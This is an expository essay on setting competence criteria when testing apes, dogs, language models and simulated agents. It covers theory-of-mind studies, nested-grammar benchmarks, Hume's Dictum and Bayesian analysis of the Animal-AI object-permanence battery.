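An ape that passes must have used its own experience in some way, but it need not have attributed an experience to anyone else. It might have learned that one barrier blocks lines of sight and the other does not, and combined this with a rule that others go for food when there is a clear line from their eyes to it. The philosopher Robert Lurz and others have raised this objection, and both Karg and colleagues and Kano and colleagues acknowledge it. Povinelli lists both studies among those that the Asymmetric Dependency Problem undermines.

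Meltzoff and Brooks have an answer to part of this. A screen is see-through only for someone looking from the right position. A subject that learns this for itself and applies it to another individual has learned something about looking, not just about the material. The psychologist Gergely Csibra also requires the subject to understand that seeing gives the other individual a representation of the object, which can be wrong. In his view, a subject that treats seeing as a physical relation between eyes and an object does not yet have the concept of seeing.

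Bugnyar and colleagues use a less demanding competency criterion than these, from the psychologist Andrew Whiten. He would credit an animal with representing a mental state if it groups many signs and many responses under one inner code, called an *intervening variable*. Suppose an animal recognises four signs that a rival can see it and adjusts three kinds of behaviour. Connecting each sign separately to each behaviour would require 4 × 3 = 12 links, but connecting them through an intervening variable requires only 4 + 3 = 7. A fifth sign would require three more separate links, but only one more to the intervening variable, after which the new sign should change all three behaviours together.

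The ravens fit this pattern because a new cue, the peephole, changed both how fast they hid food and how often they went back to it. But an inner state that stood for "there is a clear line between us" would work just as well as one for "he can see me". The ravens might therefore meet Whiten's criterion but fail Csibra's. Buckner has argued more generally that sceptics set such standards too high.

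In 2018, Lurz and colleagues tried to separate seeing from a direct line of gaze. A person sat with their back to a chimpanzee, which could see the person's face in a mirror. Chimpanzees begged more in this condition, and when the person looked back over one shoulder, than when a photograph of the face replaced the mirror. Povinelli answered that a face in a mirror looks more real than a photograph, and that a line of gaze can run via a mirror. To treat the mirror result as evidence that chimpanzees understand seeing, a researcher has to assume they know that the mirror lets the person see them, which is part of what the experiment was supposed to show.

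The psychologist Ian Apperly and the philosopher Stephen Butterfill propose a minimal system, between behaviour-reading and full theory of mind, that records where another individual last had an object in view. This record works like a belief about the object's location and would be enough to pass Kano and colleagues' test. The system can be recognised by its failure with beliefs about an object's identity. For example, someone who sees the red side of a toy on one occasion and its blue side on another may believe there are two toys. An animal that keeps only this record should not anticipate the mistake. Kano and colleagues name a test of this kind as the next step.

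### Severe tests

Halina replies that sceptics are describing ordinary underdetermination, which researchers in every science face without abandoning the hypotheses they test. Data are good evidence for a hypothesis only if they fit it and come from a *severe test*, a procedure that would very probably have produced a conflicting result if the hypothesis were false. Halina takes this idea from the philosopher Deborah Mayo.

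Halina illustrates this with a runner who weighs 50 kilograms before and after a marathon, on a scale that registers only changes of a kilogram or more. The readings are good evidence that the runner did not lose more than five kilograms, because the scale would have shown such a loss. They are also consistent with the runner losing no more than half a kilogram, but they are poor evidence for that claim, because the readings would have been the same if the runner had lost 800 grams.

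Halina argues that someone who claims that chimpanzees know what others see is predicting differences between conditions that may not appear, so each experiment could count against the claim. Behaviour-reading does not run this risk, because its defenders can find a suitable rule if the chimpanzees succeed and count it as support if they fail. Its fit with the results is therefore no evidence that it is true, since its defenders could have made it fit even if it were false.

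Halina's argument defeats one sceptical conclusion, that a positive result supports behaviour-reading as much as it supports theory of mind. It is less successful in showing that the same experiments are severe tests of theory of mind. A 5% significance level limits the risk of mistaking chance for a real difference between conditions, but not the risk of mistaking one cause of that difference for another. If chimpanzees are actually tracking clear lines of sight, the food-competition experiment will still produce the positive result, so it cannot rule out that possibility.

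Defenders of theory of mind do not always count failed tests against their hypothesis either. When the chimpanzees ignored the masks, Karg and colleagues suggested that gaze-following might be too automatic to reveal what the animals knew, and that chimpanzees do better in competition. Both explanations are reasonable, but both came after the result. According to Povinelli, researchers who had favoured the contrast between competition and cooperation later found that it does not explain the failures. A hypothesis is at little risk of being refuted if researchers count successes as support for it but blame failures only on the method.

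Heyes's design is a more severe test because it can expose at least one way in which the hypothesis that apes have theory of mind might be false. An ape that relied only on rules learned from watching others should show no preference in the self-experience test. The dogs' results also show that animals can remember which screen is transparent and still fail.

### A rival built after the result

Critics propose some rival explanations only after a positive result. One such explanation, tailored to the self-experience test, is that an ape uses first-hand knowledge of which materials block a line of sight. It predicts the same choices as theory of mind. Halina would not take such an explanation seriously until there was some independent evidence for it. Otherwise, critics could invent alternatives faster than anyone could test them.

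Bayes' rule can show the effect and limits of the late rival account, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose that before a self-experience test, an observer assigns a 20% probability to apes attributing seeing, 10% to their using lines of sight in the tailored way, and 70% to their using only rules learned from others. A positive result has a probability of 80% under each of the first two accounts and 5% under the third. The result is positive.

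| Account | Before | Probability of a positive result | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apes attribute seeing | 20% | 80% | 58% |
| Apes use lines of sight and first-hand knowledge of barriers | 10% | 80% | 29% |
| Apes use only rules learned from others | 70% | 5% | 13% |

The result has raised the probability of theory of mind from 20% to 58%, even though the tailored version of behaviour-reading predicts it equally well. The tailored version has become more probable by the same factor, so theory of mind is still twice as probable as that version. The other version of behaviour-reading has become much less probable, which a critic who considers only the tailored version will overlook when concluding that nothing has changed.

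The outcome depends heavily on the middle row. If the observer had given the line-of-sight account 70% at the start and the learned rules only 10%, the same result would raise theory of mind from 20% to just 22%. Halina is therefore asking for independent evidence that would justify a high starting number in that row. Whether anyone thought of the account before the experiment does not matter.

The line-of-sight account has some independent support. Karg and colleagues cite several studies showing that chimpanzees follow gaze around barriers and take into account the positions of the looker and the object. The additional claim that apes learn from their own experience which materials block a line, and apply this to others without representing sight, lacks separate support. Halina's reply therefore works well against a rule invented for a single experiment, but less well against one that extends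 something chimpanzees are already known to do.

Pfungst's explanation of Clever Hans also came after the horse's successes, and it became convincing because he tested new predictions from it. Defenders of the line-of-sight account could do the same by specifying a situation where an ape that only tracks lines of sight would make a mistake and an ape that understands seeing would not.

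## Nested grammar in people and language models: where to set the pass mark

Chimpanzees stealing food preferred the box that the experimenter could not see into, but only about 56% of the time. Researchers need a competency criterion to decide whether that is enough to say that chimpanzees know what others see, and no extra control could settle the question. They must also choose a criterion when testing grammar, where they can give people and language models almost the same test and see how well people score.

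### Sentences inside sentences

The sentence "The cat that the dog chased meowed" puts one clause, "that the dog chased", in the middle of another. Linguists call this *centre embedding*, and a writer can do it more than once, as in "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died." The reader has to pair the nouns and verbs from the inside out: the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse, and the mouse died. The sentence is grammatical, but most people struggle with it.

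The rule behind such sentences is *recursive*, meaning it can apply to its own output. Someone who has the rule could in principle understand any number of levels of nesting, unlike someone who has only memorised common sentence patterns.

The usual test relies on agreement between nouns and verbs. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", "holds" is singular because of "man", and "are" is plural because of "keys". A person or model that matched each verb to the nearest noun, or remembered only the first noun, would wrongly choose "hold". Researchers give a language model the words before "holds" and check whether it assigns a higher probability to "holds" or "hold". Guessing would be right half the time.

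### People ahead, then models ahead

Yair Lakretz and colleagues, in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), compared Italian speakers with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time and updates a memory. They first switched off units in 20 such networks of 1,300 units each. On average, switching off two units reduced accuracy on long-distance plural agreement to chance. The researchers predicted that such a small mechanism could track only one noun at a time, so the network would fail on the inner verb when other words separated both verbs from their nouns. The network did worse than chance on these inner verbs, mostly because it made them agree in number with the outer noun.

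The 61 students in the human experiment saw sentences one word at a time and reported mistakes. They also found the inner verb harder, but did slightly better than chance on it (p = 0.028).

Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues tested eight transformers in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (2022). The transformers were almost perfect when the inner noun and verb were close together, but Raphaël Millière's *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reports that one transformer, GPT-2 XL, fell below chance when a three-word phrase such as "near the cabinet" came between them. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that transformers have a fundamental limitation that people do not.

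Andrew Lampinen questioned that comparison in a 2024 paper. The students had received instructions, 40 practice sentences in each of two sessions, and feedback after every answer, while the models had received none of these. Lampinen therefore gave Chinchilla, a larger transformer, several example sentences before each test sentence.

| Subject | Preparation | Hardest inner verb |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | None | Below chance |
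| Italian speakers | Instructions, practice and feedback | Slightly above chance |
| GPT-2 XL | None | Below chance |
| Chinchilla | Several examples before each sentence | Better than the people |

Chinchilla also did well on sentences with deeper nesting than the students had seen. Lampinen reanalysed the students' answers and found that, even after practice, the students seemed to perform near chance the first few times they met the difficult structures. The apparent advantage of people over transformers therefore depended largely on preparation. The LSTM's failure is harder to attribute to a lack of preparation, because the researchers had predicted it from the network's internal mechanism.

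Even the matched comparison is imperfect. The students' score counted only the mistakes they missed, so a student who answered "correct" whenever unsure would have scored badly. The models could not have that bias, because they had to prefer one verb form or the other.

### What a subject knows and what it does

Lampinen's result depends on the distinction between competence and performance, which the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in the 1960s. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) defines *competence* as what a system knows and *performance* as what it does when it has to use that knowledge. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Someone who loses track of the nested sentence about the mouse, the cat and the dog may know the rule but run out of working memory. By contrast, an English speaker who cannot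 follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues against the idea that human grammar forbids more than one or two levels of nesting. A limit on performance explains why people react slowly to more deeply nested sentences and make various errors with them, whereas a grammatical rule would explain only why the sentences are unacceptable. The paper adds that current language models offer no good explanation of why difficulty increases with depth. This is an objection to using the models as theories of human language, but it doesn't settle whether they can process the sentences.

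In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) define performance and competence without assuming that a machine knows anything. Performance is how closely behaviour meets a standard of success on a task. Competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under fair conditions. They also name two errors that can lead researchers to underestimate a model.

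*Auxiliary oversight* is overlooking the possibility that an auxiliary factor caused a failure. The comparison between trained students and unprepared models is one of their examples. Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factor:

- **Task demands.** Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank asked models which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the two sentences. The second method often gave better results because it did not require the models to make explicit judgements about grammar.
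- **Computational bottlenecks.** A student may fail a problem in their head but solve it on paper. Language models can also solve some problems only if they write out intermediate steps.
- **Mechanistic interference.** Another process inside the system may get in the way. Small transformers trained on clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 can equal 2, sometimes develop a general method but still get new sums wrong until later training removes answers they had memorised.

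The other error, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is dismissing a success because the mechanism is not human. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a network that learns a general way to add can add, even if no person uses that method. In a preprint of the same paper, they contrast this network with a giant table of memorised sums, which would fail on sums it does not contain.

Some linguists deny that language models have any real grasp of grammar because the models are statistical systems trained to predict words. If competence requires a humanlike mechanism by definition, no test result could change that verdict. But a mechanism is still relevant when it limits what a subject can do. The LSTM's way of tracking nouns worked for common sentences but failed on rare ones, and that failure is a better objection than the mechanism's being unlike a person's.

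### When a model can write out its reasoning

Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, tested versions of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 360 sentences with one to six levels of embedding. Half described plausible events, such as "The cat that the mouse evaded pounced". The other half had the same structure but described odd events, such as "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted". A model that follows the structure should do equally well on both halves, while one that uses a surface heuristic, guessing from what cats and horses usually do, should do worse on the odd sentences.

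The easy questions asked who did what. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered them either directly or after writing out its reasoning:

| Levels of embedding | Direct, plausible | Direct, odd | With reasoning, plausible | With reasoning, odd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 100% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 66.9% | 97.9% | 93.4% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |

At six levels of nesting, Claude's direct answers were 38 points less accurate for implausible sentences than for plausible ones, so it was apparently relying heavily on plausibility. Reasoning reduced the gap to less than 3 points. Claude could follow the structure much better than its direct answers suggested, as we would expect if a computational bottleneck limited those answers. Gemini and DeepSeek gained more from reasoning on the plausible sentences, so reasoning does not stop every model from relying on plausibility.

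The paper also reports a median gap of 26.8 points for Claude's direct answers across all question types and levels. The median probably includes gaps in both directions, because Claude's average advantage on plausible sentences was only about 8 points.

Claude did much worse on the hard questions, even with simple sentences. At one level of embedding, it directly and correctly answered 99.2% of the easy questions about plausible sentences, but only 44.5% of the hard ones. Some of the hard questions are odd. For "The dog that the mailman startled barked", the benchmark asks about the consequence of the dog's involvement and expects the answer "none". A reader who understood the sentence might reply that the dog barked. Scores on the hard questions therefore partly measure whether a subject can guess what the question means, an auxiliary factor.

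Newer models have replaced all the models in this study, so the results are more useful for showing what difference reasoning makes than for showing how much nesting current models can handle.

### Anthropofabulation

Researchers often compare such scores with human performance to decide whether they are good enough. Buckner coined the word *anthropofabulation* for the tendency to define a vague psychological term by human ability, and to overestimate that ability, when setting competence criteria. Researchers who do this may forget, for example, that people invent careful reasons for things they did on a whim and sometimes remember events that never happened.

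Buckner developed the idea in response to the dispute over theory of mind in apes. Povinelli required animals to reason about mental states across many contexts, but conceded that people do not rely on this ability in most everyday interactions. Buckner uses "ms" for a representation of another's mental state, "ms+" for one as reliable as people typically have, and "ms++" for one that matches the best human performance. The sceptics demanded ms++ from chimpanzees and did not count anything less as genuine theory of mind.

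Low reliability does not show that a representation is missing. A subordinate animal loses a little time if it flees too readily, but it may die if it misses a dominant animal's anger. An inner state that signals anger too often could therefore be more useful to the animal than a more accurate one that sometimes misses a threat.

Buckner's remedy draws on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who wrote that when explaining a mental operation common to people and animals, "we must apply the same hypothesis to both". Hume complained that philosophers assumed a refinement of thought beyond the capacity of animals, and even of children and ordinary people. Buckner turns this into a rule for choosing competence criteria, *Hume's Dictum*. Researchers should be equally sceptical about both sides of a comparison and set the pass mark by the typical performance of children and ordinary adults,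 rather than by the best human performance.

Being equally sceptical about two groups' results includes considering how their backgrounds differ. Many experiments have compared captive chimpanzees with children who had grown up in ordinary surroundings and had a parent nearby. Povinelli and Eddy's chimpanzees failed several begging tasks, but chimpanzees in a later study passed some of the same tasks. The researchers in the later study thought this was because their animals had more experience of working with people.

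Hume's Dictum is compatible with Morgan's Canon, at least on the Canon's weak reading. Researchers use the Dictum to choose a fair pass mark and the Canon to avoid concluding too quickly that an animal has reached it. Researchers who follow the Dictum can still study exceptional human abilities, as long as they do not treat these as the only genuine form of a capacity.

The Dictum does not specify exactly where to put the mark. If researchers compare animals with six-month-old infants, almost any animal will pass, but perhaps none will pass a comparison with twenty-year-olds. Buckner suggests using children who have not yet had much of the learning or culture that an animal could not share. This rules out extreme standards but leaves a wide range.

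Madhusudan and colleagues provide a small human comparison for nested sentences. Twenty-four volunteers each answered six questions about one sentence. The table shows the volunteers' scores on plausible sentences alongside Claude's averages over the easy, medium and hard questions.

| Levels of embedding | People | Claude, direct | Claude, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 80% | 89% |
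| 2 | 67% | 70% | 84% |
| 3 | 39% | 61% | 86% |
| 4 | 72% | 58% | 86% |

Each human figure comes from only 18 answers by three people about a single sentence. The rise from 39% to 72% probably reflects differences between the two sentences, or between the two groups of three people, more than it reflects human grammar. But the scores give no reason to think that ordinary readers handle three levels reliably. Millière also describes a study in which people were near chance on centre embedding but did much better on other constructions. A researcher who requires near-perfect answers at three levels is setting the pass mark above both human scores.

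### The same bias with neural networks

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, extends the argument to deep neural networks. Critics say that these networks need too much data, that small changes to an image can fool them, that nobody can interpret them, and that they exploit loopholes in how their trainers reward them. Buckner replies that people share many of these weaknesses and that critics have not examined human performance closely enough.

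The Go-playing program AlphaGo learned from more than 160,000 recorded human games and over 100 million games against itself. Its opponent Lee Sedol could not have played more than 50,000. Buckner answers such comparisons by arguing that people learn from many more training examples than common sense suggests. He leaves language out of the article because he thinks it needs separate treatment, so applying his argument to nested grammar goes beyond what he defends there.

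Firestone gives experimental support for part of the argument. Some image-recognition networks confidently label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". Nobody would call it that unprompted, but people can describe it freely, for example as "grey bars on a swirling background", while the networks must choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from those labels too, the people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

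Researchers can also put human limits on a machine. One team passed images through a model of the human retina before feeding them to a network. To make the network mistake a cat for a dog, the team then had to change the image so much that people who saw it briefly also called it a dog. A fair test may have to use different materials for subjects with different needs. Psychologists who study learning from rewards give money to adults and water to rats, because money would not motivate a rat.

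People's failures can show that a pass mark is too high, but not that a machine reaches a lower one. People and machines may also fail for different reasons. Three levels of embedding may overload a person's memory, while a model answering directly may be relying on which events are plausible.

### When an excuse is legitimate

A researcher who blames every failure on an auxiliary factor can never be shown to be wrong about competence. But if the factor did cause the failure, performance should improve when the researcher removes it, which makes the explanation testable.

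Suppose someone claims that a model can process nested sentences but that an unfamiliar test usually hides the ability. As an invented example, say a competent model would fail the test 90% of the time and an incompetent one 95%. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.95, so it is almost no evidence against competence. Now suppose the researcher makes the task familiar, so that a competent model would pass 90% of the time and an incompetent one only 5%. Another failure would have a ratio of 0.10 / 0.95, or roughly 1 to 9.5. It would count much more heavily against the claim, because unfamiliarity could no longer explain it.

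Firestone describes two reasonable excuses for failure, one that passed such a test and one that did not. Infants drop their toys as though they do not know that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists let infants just watch, the infants looked longer at objects that seemed to float than at objects resting on a surface, so this excuse turned out to be right. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, but their vocal tracts may be unsuited to speech. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar, so this excuse failed.

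Millière and Rathkopf also require an auxiliary demand to be conceptually independent of the capacity being tested. Researchers can disagree about whether a demand meets this condition. For example, language models did well on letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" but worse when the puzzle used a shuffled alphabet. Critics took this as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models did poorly without a tool such as a program. If this explains the drop in performance, models with such a tool should recover. Even then, a critic could argue that keeping track of positions is part of seeing the analogy.

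Help given during a test must remove obstacles without supplying the ability being tested. Chinchilla might have learned to handle nested sentences from Lampinen's examples rather than already being able to. It might also have copied from the examples, as the small networks copied from their input to answer questions about order, though copying would be much less useful if the examples used different words and structures from the test. The students might have learned something from their practice and feedback too, so the same doubt applies to them. Chinchilla still did at least as well as people under roughly similar conditions, even if neither could have done so without help.

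Researchers who attribute a failure to an obstacle inside the system need evidence that the obstacle exists, because otherwise they have only redescribed the failure. Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that explaining failures by mechanistic interference is too charitable, and that a model has only a fragile competence if another process often overrides its method. They answer that researchers can sometimes isolate the general method from the process that interferes with it, as in the clock-arithmetic networks.

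Some failures remain after other reasonable explanations are ruled out. Nine image-recognition networks could learn to judge whether one shape was inside another but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. Poor visual ability did not explain this failure, and the networks had the same two answers to choose from as people did. Firestone therefore counts it as a real difference between those networks and people.

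### How consistent success must be

Competent subjects make occasional mistakes. The Italian students got some of the simplest sentences wrong, probably because their attention lapsed. A criterion that allows no errors would fail them, but one that requires only a single correct answer would pass anyone who guessed right once.

An average score doesn't show how errors are distributed. Suppose two models each answer 97% of questions correctly. Model A always fails the same 3% of questions, while Model B has an independent 3% chance of failing any question on each attempt. The table shows the share of questions each model would get right on every attempt.

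| Attempts at each question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 97% |
| 5 | 97% | 86% |
| 20 | 97% | 54% |

A researcher who asked each question only once could not tell these models apart. Repeating the questions would distinguish them, because Model A's errors recur on the same questions while Model B's can occur on any question. A stricter criterion would also require correct answers to close variants of each question, such as a nested sentence with different nouns.

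A model that answers the same question correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others may have the right method but sometimes fail to carry it out. Failure on a variant that changes only irrelevant details suggests that the model was relying on one of those details. Researchers can distinguish these cases by asking the identical question many times and comparing the results with those for the variants.

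Which errors count also depends on the claim being tested. Suppose a model fails some questions because it misreads a picture. Those errors count against the claim that the model can do what people find easy, because perception is part of that capacity. But if a researcher wants to measure reasoning, poor perception is an auxiliary factor, and the test should present the same information in words.

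How consistent a system must be to pass depends on the purpose of the test. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as what a system can do under fair conditions, so an occasional failure need not count against it. But someone who plans to use a model's answers without checking them needs to know how often it fails. Hume's Dictum would require testing people on the same repeated questions and variants before calling a model less consistent than people.

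For nested grammar, the type of error matters more than a few points of accuracy. A model that gets one sentence in twenty wrong may well be following the structure if its errors don't depend on what the sentence is about. A model with the same error rate that fails only when the events are unlikely, such as a cat chasing a dog, is probably using what it has learned about dogs and cats to guess who chased whom.

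## Hidden objects: testing the test on simulated agents

A model's mistakes on odd nested sentences suggest that it is guessing from what cats and dogs usually do. Real dogs' mistakes were just as informative in tests of *object permanence*, the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. The dogs were following a container, and researchers misinterpreted their searches for years. The researchers had no dog whose abilities they already knew, so they could not try the test out first. Researchers who work with simulated agents can create subjects with known abilities. In 2023 one group created thirty, including two designed to produce misleading results on a test of object permanence.

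### Dogs and the moving container

Jean Piaget divided the development of object permanence in infants into six stages, which *Object permanence in domestic cats (Felis catus) using violation-of-expectancy* describes. At stage 4, infants can find an object after watching someone hide it. At stage 6, which they usually reach between 18 and 24 months, they can find an object that someone has moved covertly, normally inside a container or behind a barrier.

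Dogs seemed to fail the stage 6 test, in which an experimenter leaves a treat behind a screen and then shows the dog the empty container. As Voudouris and colleagues recount, the dogs were tracking the container instead of the treat.

Some experimenters in the 1990s had reported that dogs passed, and the container could explain this too. A dog that heads for the container will find the treat if the container comes to rest beside the right screen, but will search in the wrong place if it comes to rest somewhere else. The container's final position could therefore produce either a false positive or a false negative.

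Later experimenters did without the moving container. In one design, a dog watched someone put a bowl of food into one of two identical boxes at the ends of a long beam, and the beam then turned. After a half turn, dogs chose the right box only 34% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. An empty box now stood where the full one had been, which probably misled them. After a quarter turn, neither box stood in an old position, and the dogs were right 82% of the time. When a barrier hid the quarter turn from them, their score fell to 53%, so they were not smelling the food or picking up cues from the experimenter.

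These dogs might still have associated the box with food and kept their eyes on it, without thinking about the food inside. *Now You See It, Now You Don't* (Zentall and Pattison, 2016) reports supporting evidence from a different measure, *violation of expectancy*. Researchers show the subject an event that should be impossible if hidden objects continue to exist, and check whether the subject looks at it longer than at an ordinary event. The dog doesn't have to choose where to search, so a distracting container can't send it to the wrong place.

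### The Animal-AI Environment

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a video game in which artificial agents take tests from animal research. The agent moves around a fenced square arena, 40 times as wide as the agent, which researchers fill with walls, ramps, tunnels and boxes. It earns points by touching green or yellow balls, which serve as rewards in the way food does for an animal, but touching a red ball or an area of "lava" ends the attempt in failure. The score usually falls with every time step, which rewards speed, and researchers set a pass mark for each task. The game comes with a library of animal experiments that includes over 12,000 tasks on object permanence.

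Developers in a 2019 competition received the arena and its objects but not the test tasks, so they could not train their agents on those tasks. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) later compared 30 of the competing agents with 52 children aged 6 to 10 on 40 of the tasks. The children and agents did about equally well at basic navigation, but the agents did significantly worse at object permanence.

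The children also provided a check on the test. Six-year-olds know that hidden things still exist, so if the children had failed, the likely cause would have been the graphics or the controls. The researchers wanted to rule this out to avoid holding machines to a standard that people might not meet, which Buckner calls anthropofabulation.

### What the controls exclude

An experimenter can usually take it for granted that a hungry chick wants food and can walk to it. An agent trained by machine learning may do neither, so a test for such agents needs controls that animal researchers seldom have to run. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, used 2,188 tasks from a battery called O-PIAAGETS. It tests object permanence in three ways:

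- In 359 *cup tasks*, adapted from a test for primates, a ball drops out of sight in one of three places, and the agent has to cross a ramp to reach it.
- In 191 *grid tasks*, the ball drops into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor.
- In 36 *chick tasks*, based on an experiment with day-old chicks, the ball rolls away and the lights go out. In the dark, the ball changes direction and rolls behind a wall. When the lights come back on, the agent can work out where the ball is, because only one side has anything large enough to hide it.

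The remaining tasks are controls. The table shows how the battery deals with explanations other than the presence or absence of object permanence.

| Other explanation | How the battery checks it |
|---|---|
| The agent fails because it cannot cross ramps, avoid lava or steer | Similar layouts keep the ball in view, behind transparent walls or in shallow holes |
| The agent fails because it does not seek rewards at all | 521 basic tasks test whether it goes to a reward |
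| The agent passes a cup task by trying every place | It cannot come back after crossing the wrong ramp |
| The agent passes by repeating a route that once paid, such as forwards and then left | The position of the ball varies |
| The agent passes by going to where it last saw the ball | In some chick tasks, this leads into the lava |

The last explanation is the hardest to exclude. In the cup and grid tasks, the ball stays where it disappeared, so an agent with object permanence makes the same choices as one that goes to where it last saw the ball. Passing any number of these tasks therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two explanations.

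### Inferring abilities from task features

An agent's overall pass rate would combine all these possible causes. Burden and colleagues instead label each task with its features, such as the distance to the ball, how long it is out of sight and whether there is lava. Their statistical model, called a *measurement layout*, compares the demands of each task with the agent's abilities.

An ability has the same unit as the demand it meets. For most of the graded demands, the chance of success is

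P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − demand))

An agent with a navigation ability of 20 metres would reach a visible ball 15 metres away about 99% of the time, one 20 metres away half the time and one 25 metres away less than 1% of the time. If a task makes several demands, the model multiplies the chances of meeting each one, because good steering does not make up for bad eyesight. The demand on object permanence is the number of seconds the ball is hidden times the number of places where it could be, so a ball hidden for 3 seconds among 4 places makes a demand of 12.

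The model then uses Bayes' rule to infer an agent's abilities from its results. As an invented example, suppose an agent's navigation ability is either 20 metres or 10 metres, and it either has or lacks object permanence, with all four combinations equally likely at first. The agent finds a hidden ball it can reach 90% of the time if it has object permanence and 30% of the time, by luck, if it does not.

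The agent fails to get a ball hidden 15 metres away. It then gets a ball that stays in view at the same distance.

| What the agent is like | At first | After failing with the ball hidden | After also passing with the ball in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 metres, has object permanence | 25% | 4% | 13% |
| 20 metres, lacks it | 25% | 25% | 85% |
| 10 metres, has it | 25% | 35% | 1% |
| 10 metres, lacks it | 25% | 36% | 1% |

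The failure alone raises the probability that the agent lacks object permanence only from 50% to 61%, because poor navigation would explain it just as well. The agent's success with the visible ball raises that probability to 86%, although nothing was hidden in that task. If the agent had failed the second task too, the probability would have fallen back to about 50%, since an agent that cannot travel 15 metres will fail whether or not it has object permanence.

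The full model estimates seven abilities at once, along with any preference for left or right and a level of random noise. It needs results from only one agent, whereas many methods in human testing require a large population to compare a subject with.

Burden and colleagues first applied a simpler version to 68 agents from the 2019 competition. Two of these had similar success rates, 54% and 52%, on 69 simple tasks. The model estimated their navigation abilities at 2.5 and 3.5 on a scale that ended at 5.3, though each estimate had a standard deviation of more than 1. Nobody could check how accurate these estimates were, because the agents' real abilities were unknown.

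### Thirty agents with known abilities

The researchers therefore divided into two teams. Team A invented 30 agents, each a set of rules giving the probability of passing each task, and used those probabilities to generate a list of passes and failures for each agent. The agents never moved around the arena. Team B built the model and used it to work out what each agent was like, without having seen the designs.

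| Type of agent | Number | Example | Team B's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5 | Passes every task, or passes half of them at random | Right for all five |
| Achilles heel | 11 | Has object permanence but passes only 10% of tasks with lava | Right for most |
| Context-specific | 12 | Passes the cup tasks but fails the other hidden-object tasks | Partly right |
| Fraudster | 2 | Goes to where it last saw the ball | Wrong for both |

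Team B described about 75% of the agents correctly. Their success with the Achilles heel agents is the most useful result for anyone worried about false negatives. One of these agents passed only 53% of all tasks because it could not cope with lava, but Team B correctly concluded that it had object permanence.

Most of Team B's mistakes came from features that their model left out. One agent usually failed when the ball was behind a bright green screen, but the model did not include colour, so Team B thought the agent had a slight problem with lava. Another agent passed the cup tasks but failed the other two kinds. The model did not include the kind of task either, and the cup tasks were the only hidden-object tasks without platforms, so the pattern was put down to low object permanence and trouble with platforms.

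Both fraudsters received the same object permanence score as the agent that passed everything. Their strategy was to go to the last place they had seen the ball, which did not work in some of the chick tasks. One fraudster failed most of those tasks and, at random, about 5% of the rest. The second failed only those tasks and passed 99% of the battery.

The results did contain evidence against that fraudster. All of its failures were on the 36 hidden-object chick tasks, which make up 1.6% of the battery. If the failures had been random slips, the chance of any given two both falling among the chick tasks would have been less than 1 in 3,500. Team B's model could not use this pattern. Burden and colleagues suggest giving the chick tasks the most weight when an agent does well on everything else. The battery came closer to meeting the validity criterion than the analysis did, because it included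 tasks on which the rival hypotheses predicted different results, while the model treated failures on those tasks much like any others.

Checking the model's predictions would not have exposed the fraudsters either. The researchers held back a fifth of the tasks and had the model predict whether each agent would pass them. The model was more accurate than using the agent's overall pass rate as the prediction for 21 agents, equally accurate for four and less accurate for five, including both fraudsters. Even so, its average squared error for the fraudster with the 99% pass rate was only 0.026, compared with 0.25 for predicting 50% every time. A wrong description of an agent can predict its results very well if the description and the truth disagree on few of the new tasks.

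### Choosing the larger group

Researchers can also use a hand-built agent to check that a test can be passed. In *Discerning Quantity*, Donnelly and Keedwell (2026) did this in the Animal-AI arena with a test of *numerosity*, the ability to tell a larger group of things from a smaller one. The agent starts on a wall between two pits that contain different numbers of rewards, and it can enter only one pit. It senses the arena through nine rays, which detect what they hit and how far away it is.

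Donnelly and Keedwell tested two learning methods. A-Learning is based on theories of associative learning in animals, and PPO is a widely used way of training agents by reward. Other researchers had predicted from a simulation that A-Learning would learn to choose the larger amount of food, but the only options in that simulation were to take more food or less. In the arena, an agent must also find its way to the rewards.

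The hand-built agent turned towards whichever side had more rewards in view. It collected the larger number every time, both with one reward against two and with two against three, so the rays provided enough information to pass. An agent that moved at random provided the chance baseline.

Two further controls dealt with surface heuristics. Donnelly and Keedwell swapped the contents of the pits to expose any preference for one side. PPO agents trained in a narrow tunnel went left and those trained in an open field went right, whichever side the larger group was on. In the other control, they placed one extra reward in a random location each time, so that an agent could not succeed by memorising a route.

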